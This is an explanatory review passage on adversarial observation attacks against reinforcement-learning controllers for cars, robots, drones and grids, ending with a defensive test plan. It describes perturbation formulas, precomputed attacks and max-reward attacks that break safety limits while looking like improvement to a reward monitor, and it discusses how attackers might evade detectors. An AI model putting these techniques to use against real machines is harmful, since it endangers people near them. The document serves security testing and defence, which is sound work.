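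Considering many states made each decision take 6.8 times as long as the greedy rule on the small grid, 2.3 times on the continuous grid and about 34 times on CartPole. The slowest took only 1.14 milliseconds, but the search covered just 16 points in a four-dimensional space. At the same two points per dimension, Walker2d's 17 inputs would need 131,072 points.

The method also requires knowledge of how the environment changes from one state to the next. On the continuous grid and CartPole, the researchers calculated the possible states from the exact equations of the task. Sun and Zheng's version for images learns to estimate these states instead, so the true state is not guaranteed to be among them. Without an attack, that version scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary agent. The November study did not test the cautious rule against regularised DQN,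 ATLA or WocaR, so its results do not show which defence is strongest. The study suggests using the cautious rule only when many states remain possible or the best two actions have similar values, which might avoid much of the loss in score when there is no attack.

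## What does the weakness mean for agents that control machines and infrastructure?

Nearly all the attacks described so far ran inside a simulator, where the experimenter can change any input at any moment. Someone who attacks a working machine needs a way to change what the agent observes, enough knowledge of the agent to choose a harmful change, and enough time to compute that change before the agent acts. How far these results apply to a vehicle, a robot or a power grid depends on how easily an attacker can meet these conditions.

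### Ways into the observation

An attacker can interfere at several points between the world and the policy:

- **The scene.** The attacker changes something that the sensors look at and needs no access to the machine. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, cite earlier experiments in which altered billboards misled steering decisions and printed patches misled lane detectors.
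- **The sensor signal.** The attacker sends a false signal to the sensor itself, for example a false GPS signal.
- **The software.** The attacker changes the numbers that the machine's perception software passes to the policy.

Most experiments on reinforcement learning agents assume the attacker can change the policy's input directly, which gives the most control because the attacker can set every number exactly. A pattern on a painted sign, such as a billboard, has to stay harmful as the distance, viewing angle and light change, and the perception software may filter out part of it. But the pattern can also change part of the image by far more than one or two grey levels. Results for small changes to the policy's input are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a painted sign.

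The attacker may also need to know what counts as unsafe. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) infer the safety limits from recorded behaviour using signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measurements may change over time. The attacker starts with a template such as "the speed always stays below p" and looks for the lowest p that fits all the safe recordings. If the highest speed in them is 1.45 metres per second, the estimated limit is just above 1.45. The attacker can then save perturbations for when the machine is close to the limit.

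Fan and colleagues designed this method because earlier attacks required access to the victim's critics or explicit knowledge of the safety limits. But their attacker uses a record of safety costs to remove unsafe episodes from the recordings, and an outsider may not have that record either.

### Perturbations computed in advance

An Atari game runs at 60 frames per second, so an attacker has less than 17 milliseconds to compute and apply each perturbation. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured how long several attacks took in Pong. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds against a DQN agent and 2.1 against a PPO agent. Both agents' own computation left the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. Ten-step PGD would take roughly ten times as long as FGSM, so on the same computer it would just meet the deadline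 for the DQN agent and miss it for the PPO agent.

Besides working fast enough, an attacker using FGSM would have to rewrite the agent's memory. An Atari agent chooses each action based on four frames, and FGSM computes a perturbation for all four together, after the agent has already stored the earlier ones. Tekgul and colleagues point out that anyone with that access could replace the memory's contents outright and would not need adversarial perturbations.

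They avoid both problems by computing one perturbation in advance and adding it to the frames as they arrive. Korkmaz's results had also shown that a single perturbation can mislead an agent in many states. For a DQN, the attacker prepares as follows:

1. Record the victim for one episode and copy its Q-network.
2. Keep the states in which the choice of action matters most, judged by how much the softmax of the Q-values varies between actions.
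3. Start with no perturbation and go through these states. Wherever the current perturbation leaves the action unchanged, find the smallest addition that changes it, then limit the total to the budget.
4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action in 95 per cent of the states, or until a set number of passes is complete.

To find the smallest addition, the attacker treats the network as linear near the current input. If the preferred action leads a rival by g, and w is the gradient of the rival's Q-value minus that of the preferred action, the addition is

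Δ = g·w / ‖w‖²

In the earlier Atari example, with 28,224 inputs and slopes of size 0.01, changing each pixel by about 0.0007 would reverse a lead of 0.2.

The preparation took about 36 seconds for the DQN Pong agent, or 138 seconds when the same pattern had to work on all four frames. Adding the perturbation then took only 0.027 milliseconds. Tekgul and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents on three Atari games. With a separate pattern for each of the four frames, the attack removed more than half of the reward in every case at budgets of 0.004 (about one grey level) and above. At 0.01, it removed all of the reward in eight of the nine combinations of game and algorithm. Computing the perturbation in advance makes the attack faster, but FGSM was usually more effective at small budgets.

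A fixed pattern might be easier to apply physically, perhaps on a camera lens, although Tekgul and colleagues added it only digitally. Their attack also requires white-box access. For PPO and A2C agents, it copies the critic, which a deployed controller may not contain.

On two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, the attacker had about 8 milliseconds per step. Adding the perturbation took less than 0.03 milliseconds, as before, after 9 seconds of preparation for Walker2d and 36 seconds for Humanoid. The attack on these PPO agents lowered V, but a perturbation that lowers V need not cause a worse action, as described earlier. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say it is why attacks using V require larger budgets, of 0.2 or more.

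### When a higher reward means more danger

An attack that lowers a machine's reward may do no physical harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) gives the example of a car that is rewarded for reaching its destination quickly and must not hit anything. An attack on its reward might only make the car late. Jiang and colleagues instead train an adversary with the safety rule reversed, so that it learns to cause violations.

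Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use the critics of agents trained by safe reinforcement learning. Such an agent has one critic for the reward, Q_r, and another for the safety cost, Q_c, where PPO-type agents may need the attacker to train both. With the true state s held fixed, the max-cost attack searches for the permitted observation ŝ that maximises

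Σ_a π(a|ŝ)·Q_c(s,a)

The max-reward attack replaces Q_c with Q_r. It therefore pushes the agent towards actions that earn more reward, whereas most earlier attackers tried to reduce the reward.

Liu and colleagues consider an agent whose policy earns the most reward possible while keeping the safety cost within its limit. Any policy that earns more must exceed the limit, because otherwise it would have been the best safe policy. So if false observations make this agent earn more than it normally does, they must also make it unsafe.

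Suppose a robot earns one point per metre and must stay below 1.5 metres per second. It normally drives at 1.4. An attacker lowers its speed reading by 0.2, and the robot accelerates until the reading returns to 1.4. Its true speed is now 1.6, which breaks the limit at every step but earns 14 per cent more reward, so a supervisor who watches only distance would see an improvement.

The argument assumes that the agent already follows the best safe policy and that the attack increases its total reward. If the robot had learned to drive at only 1.1 metres per second, the same false reading would raise its speed to 1.3, and it would earn more without breaking the limit. The attack may also fail to increase the reward, because Q_r assumes that the agent acts normally after the current step.

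Liu and colleagues tested both attacks in simulation on agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises safety violations. In the "run" tasks, the agent earns reward for speed but must stay within a corridor and below a speed limit. In the "circle" tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside the safe area. Each cell gives the average reward per episode, then the average safety cost:

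| Task | ε | No attack | Max-cost attack | Max-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

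Both attacks increased the safety cost in all six tasks. The max-reward attack also increased the reward in four of them, as predicted. But the reward fell by a third in Car-Circle and by 83 per cent in Drone-Circle, and an operator who monitored it would probably have noticed the attack in those two tasks. Liu and colleagues' description of the attack as stealthy therefore fits four of their six tasks.

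In Drone-Circle, a simpler attack did more harm and was harder to notice. This version of MAD perturbed the observation only when the cost critic estimated a high risk, and it raised the cost to 29 while leaving 90 per cent of the reward. The totals under the critic attacks may be low partly because the drone crashed early, which ends the episode and stops the cost from accumulating. A more destructive attack can therefore produce a lower total cost. When Fan and colleagues attacked a similar drone task, a larger attack budget raised the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 per cent.

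### Keeping a margin

An agent that gains reward by going faster will learn to drive close to its speed limit, where a small error is enough to break it. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much an attack in a single state can raise the expected safety cost:

2·L·ε·C_max·[p + γ/(1 − γ)]

L measures how sharply the action probabilities change with the observation, C_max is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability that any action leads directly from this state to an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues conclude from the p term that a safe agent should stay far from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support. With γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99, while p is at most 1, so staying far from unsafe states lowers the bound by at most 1 per cent.

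An experiment by Fan and colleagues gives better evidence. Some of their simulated cars, trained with a different safe-learning algorithm, drove more slowly and earned 721 to 794 points instead of 853, or 7 to 15 per cent less. At attack budgets up to 0.10, these cars had no violations, even when the attacker used the cars' own gradients. At 0.20, the attack used up the safety margin that slower driving had given them, and they had 29 to 68 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 257 for the faster car.

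### Attacks on part of a team

Power grids, traffic signals and groups of drones may use several agents that share a task. If an attacker misleads some of them, the others may be able to prevent an accident. For example, if one car at an intersection drives forward too early, the others can brake. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) call this response cooperative resistance and include it in their attack.

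Their MinMax attack changes the observations of some agents but not the others. It has two stages:

1. The attacker chooses target actions for the misled agents. For each candidate, the attacker estimates the small response by the other agents that would reduce the harm most, then improves the targets against that response.
2. The attacker uses PGD to find an observation within the budget that brings each misled agent's action as close as possible to its target.

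If a_M denotes the actions of the misled agents and a_U the normal actions of the others, the first stage solves

max over a_M of [min over ν of Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν)]

ν is the response of the other agents, which the attacker limits to a small fraction of the usual random variation in their actions. Q is the team's cost critic in MinMax-C and the team's reward critic in MinMax-R. This is a white-box attack, since the attacker needs the true state, the policies of all the agents and a critic.

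Zhu and colleagues tested four safe-learning algorithms on a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents. They compared MinMax with random noise, MAD, and Liu and colleagues' max-cost and max-reward attacks. The table shows the average total safety cost per episode when the attacker misled three agents chosen at random, with ε = 0.06:

| Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Max-cost | Max-reward | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
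|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 129.8 | 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 50.1 |

One of the two MinMax versions caused the highest cost in every row, and the team's reward stayed above its normal level under both. But the size of the advantage varied. Against MACPO, MinMax-C beat random noise by only one point, with standard deviations above 40. The case for a directed attack is clearest with MAPPO-Lagrangian, which had no safety cost under random noise or MAD. Even there, MinMax's lead over the ordinary max-cost attack was less than three points, with standard deviations above nine. These costs are totals, so they do not show the share of steps or episodes in which the team broke a safety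 rule.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the extra cost from attacking one step. The bound is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of misled agents. In their experiment, the extra cost grew more slowly than the bound, roughly in proportion to the number of misled agents. Against WCMASAC, MinMax-C added about 6 points of cost with one misled agent, 12 with two and 19 with three.

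Each attacked step took about 0.6 seconds to compute. A controller that acts ten times per second would leave only 0.1 seconds per step, so this version would be too slow to attack it live. Developers can still use it for testing, since they can pause a simulator during the computation.

### What has run on real machines

Most of the evidence on driving comes from simulation. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN for simulated highway driving and attacked it with FGSM. The share of episodes with a collision rose from 3 to 50 per cent on the highway and from 1 to 69 per cent in merging traffic. Averaging the outputs of three input filters lowered the collision rates under attack to 9 and 2 per cent respectively. However, the attacker computed the perturbations for the policy alone, so an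 attacker who accounted for the filters might do more damage.

The DQN in the RoAd-RL benchmark kept 97 per cent of its highway reward under FGSM. The two studies trained their agents separately and measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. But a good result for one highway agent does not mean that another will be safe on the same task.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues ran part of the test on a real car, an Audi Q8 driving through three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. The car's perception software produced 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. A network used these numbers to predict the car's path over 20 time steps, or about two seconds. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.05. Without an attack, the predicted final position was less than 10 centimetres from the true one. FGSM raised the error to between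 1.9 and 3 metres, and ten-step PGD raised it to between 5.3 and 8 metres.

The networks did not control the car, so the attack could not change its path. In an open-loop test like this, a bad prediction has no effect on the next observation. If the predictions did steer the car, the networks would make a new one a fraction of a second later. That prediction might correct the car's course, or a continuing attack might push it further off. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based self-driving systems, calls open-loop tests insufficient for this reason and tests complete systems in a simulator that responds to their actions.

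The Audi experiment also differs from most others here because its networks learned from recorded driving rather than by reinforcement learning. Two learned to copy the recorded paths directly, and the third was also trained against another network, which was trained to distinguish its paths from real ones. None of the three networks was consistently more robust than the others.

Fan and colleagues' test on a small wheeled robot is the only one here in which an attack changed the movements of a real machine trained by reinforcement learning. In the demonstration-guided attack described earlier, the robot left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. A small computer on the robot handled the sensors and motors, while a workstation ran both the policy and the attack, the most convenient arrangement for the attacker. The robot's training allowed it to exceed 0.36 metres per second in no more than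 5 per cent of steps, so the test provides little evidence about fast vehicles.

An attack using the critic was less effective on this robot, which left the track in 3 of 10 runs. PPO had provided only a state-value critic for the safety cost, so Fan and colleagues looked for observations with a high cost estimate from this critic. They found that the estimate barely changed within the budget and that following its gradient mainly made the robot slow down.

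Amiri's *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* tested a robust training method called RADAR on benchmarks for power-grid voltage control and lane keeping. Compared with strong alternatives, RADAR earned up to 35 per cent more reward in the worst case and had over 80 per cent fewer safety violations. These results come from benchmarks rather than a working grid. There is even less evidence on traffic signals. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues cite work on detecting attacks on traffic controllers, and Zhu and colleagues name signal control as a use for multi-agent learning but did not test it.

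Researchers ran all of these attacks as tests, and none targeted an agent in commercial service. The tests show what an attacker with a given kind of access could do, but not whether any real attacker has tried it.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Someone who can rewrite a car's sensor data may have simpler ways to cause a crash. They could erase an obstacle from the data, freeze the camera image or, with access to the right software, send false steering commands. For a similar reason, Tekgul and colleagues exclude attackers who can rewrite the agent's memory.

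But an attacker who can alter the sensor data cannot always reach the controls, and large changes to the data are easier to detect. A simple check can catch a frozen image or an impossible position, whereas a small perturbation may pass as normal sensor error. An attacker who wants a machine to break its safety limits unnoticed for weeks therefore has more reason to use small perturbations than one who wants a single crash. People with no access to the software can also alter the scene that the sensors observe, although the experiments on policy inputs do not show how well such attacks would work.

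Redundant sensors can make the attacker's budget much smaller. Suppose the car near the right-hand line compares its position with a second sensor and stops if they differ by more than 0.1 metres. Ignoring ordinary measurement errors, an attacker who controls one sensor can shift its reading by at most 0.1 metres without stopping the car. The earlier attack, which moved the reading from 0.8 to 0.5 metres, would trigger the check. Physical laws allow similar checks, because a car cannot move sideways by a metre in a hundredth of a second, and the voltages and currents in connected parts of a grid have to be consistent.

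These checks work only if the attacker cannot change all the readings consistently. In the wheeled robot and Audi tests, the attacker changed the data after the perception software had processed it, so comparing the original sensors would not have helped. Some agents also fail when the changes are very small. In the Audi test, a change of 0.05 corresponds to 5 centimetres in position or about 3 degrees in heading, which a check on sensor agreement might well allow.

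Ten of the 97 numbers in that test indicate whether each slot for a nearby road user is filled, so they should be either 0 or 1. The attacker could change them to values such as 0.95, which the unaltered software would never produce. A simple check could reject these impossible values, so the published errors may overstate what an attacker could do against a system with such a check.

In many tasks, an agent can make some mistakes without serious consequences. The slower simulated cars had no violations at moderate attack budgets, and several highway agents kept nearly all of their reward. This protection depends on the agent, its margin and the kind of mistake, since some mistakes, such as a robot arm hitting someone, can't be undone.

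A machine that copes with ordinary sensor noise may still fail under attack. When Fan and colleagues used the robot's own gradients to craft perturbations with a budget of 0.2, the robot left the track in all nine runs, typically after 35 steps. Random perturbations of the same size never drove it off the track in nine runs.

### What to test before deployment

An operator can turn these findings into a test plan:

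1. **Set the budget from the machine.** For each sensor and software connection, work out how far a false reading could deviate before an existing check would reject it. Use a separate limit for each input, in physical units, because one ε can mean 5 centimetres for one number and an impossible value for another.
2. **Let the actions affect the next observation.** Start in a simulator, then use the real machine at low speed with an independent emergency stop. An open-loop test can find sensitive inputs but cannot show whether the machine recovers.
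3. **Attack safety as well as reward.** Include attacks that raise the reward, attacks that raise the safety cost, and an adversary trained over whole episodes. Give the testers the weights and any critics, even if an outsider would not have them.
4. **Include the filters and monitors in the attack.** Otherwise, the test measures only whether an attacker who does not know about them would succeed.
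5. **Try perturbations computed in advance.** An attack that is too slow to run live may still yield a fixed pattern that works.
6. **Record the kind of failure.** Report violations per step, collisions, early endings and reward separately, and compare each with the results under random noise of the same size.

The monitoring system needs the same scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one, and looking for cases where the reward stays normal while the cost rises. This could catch a max-reward attack, but only if the monitor measures safety through a sensor that the attacker does not control. In the speeding robot example, a monitor that used the false speed reading would still record 1.4 metres per second. Tekgul and colleagues propose a detector that looks for unusual action distributions, and report that it detected all known perturbations.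 However, an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to keep the distribution normal.

Testers should raise the perturbation budget beyond the expected level until the agent fails, because a defence may stop working just above the budget used in training. Zhang and colleagues' regularised Atari agents, for example, were less robust at budgets of 0.05 and above, and in Pong the precomputed perturbations destroyed their performance.

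Two studies of the same simulated car task also reached opposite conclusions about which defence was better. In Liu and colleagues' tests at a budget of 0.05, adversarially trained agents had safety costs of 1.4 to 9 under the critic attacks, while regularised agents had costs of 84 to 126. Fan and colleagues used their own attack, with a budget of 0.10, on agents of both kinds that Liu's team had released. Agents trained against the critic attacks had costs of 65 to 67, and regularised agents had costs of 0.8 to 56. The higher budget may explain why adversarial training did worse, but not why regularisation did better, which could be due to differences between the attacks or between individual agents. An operator therefore has to test the particular agent that will control the machine rather than rely on the reputation of its training method.

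The number of runs limits what a test can establish. If an agent fails with probability q in each independent run, it passes n runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on q is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The wheeled robot stayed on its track in all five runs with random noise, but at 95 per cent confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. Twenty runs without a failure would lower that limit to 14 per cent, and 299 would lower it to 1 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to the attack, budget and conditions tested. Retraining the agent, replacing a sensor or changing the perception software can alter any of these, so the operator would need to repeat the tests after each change.
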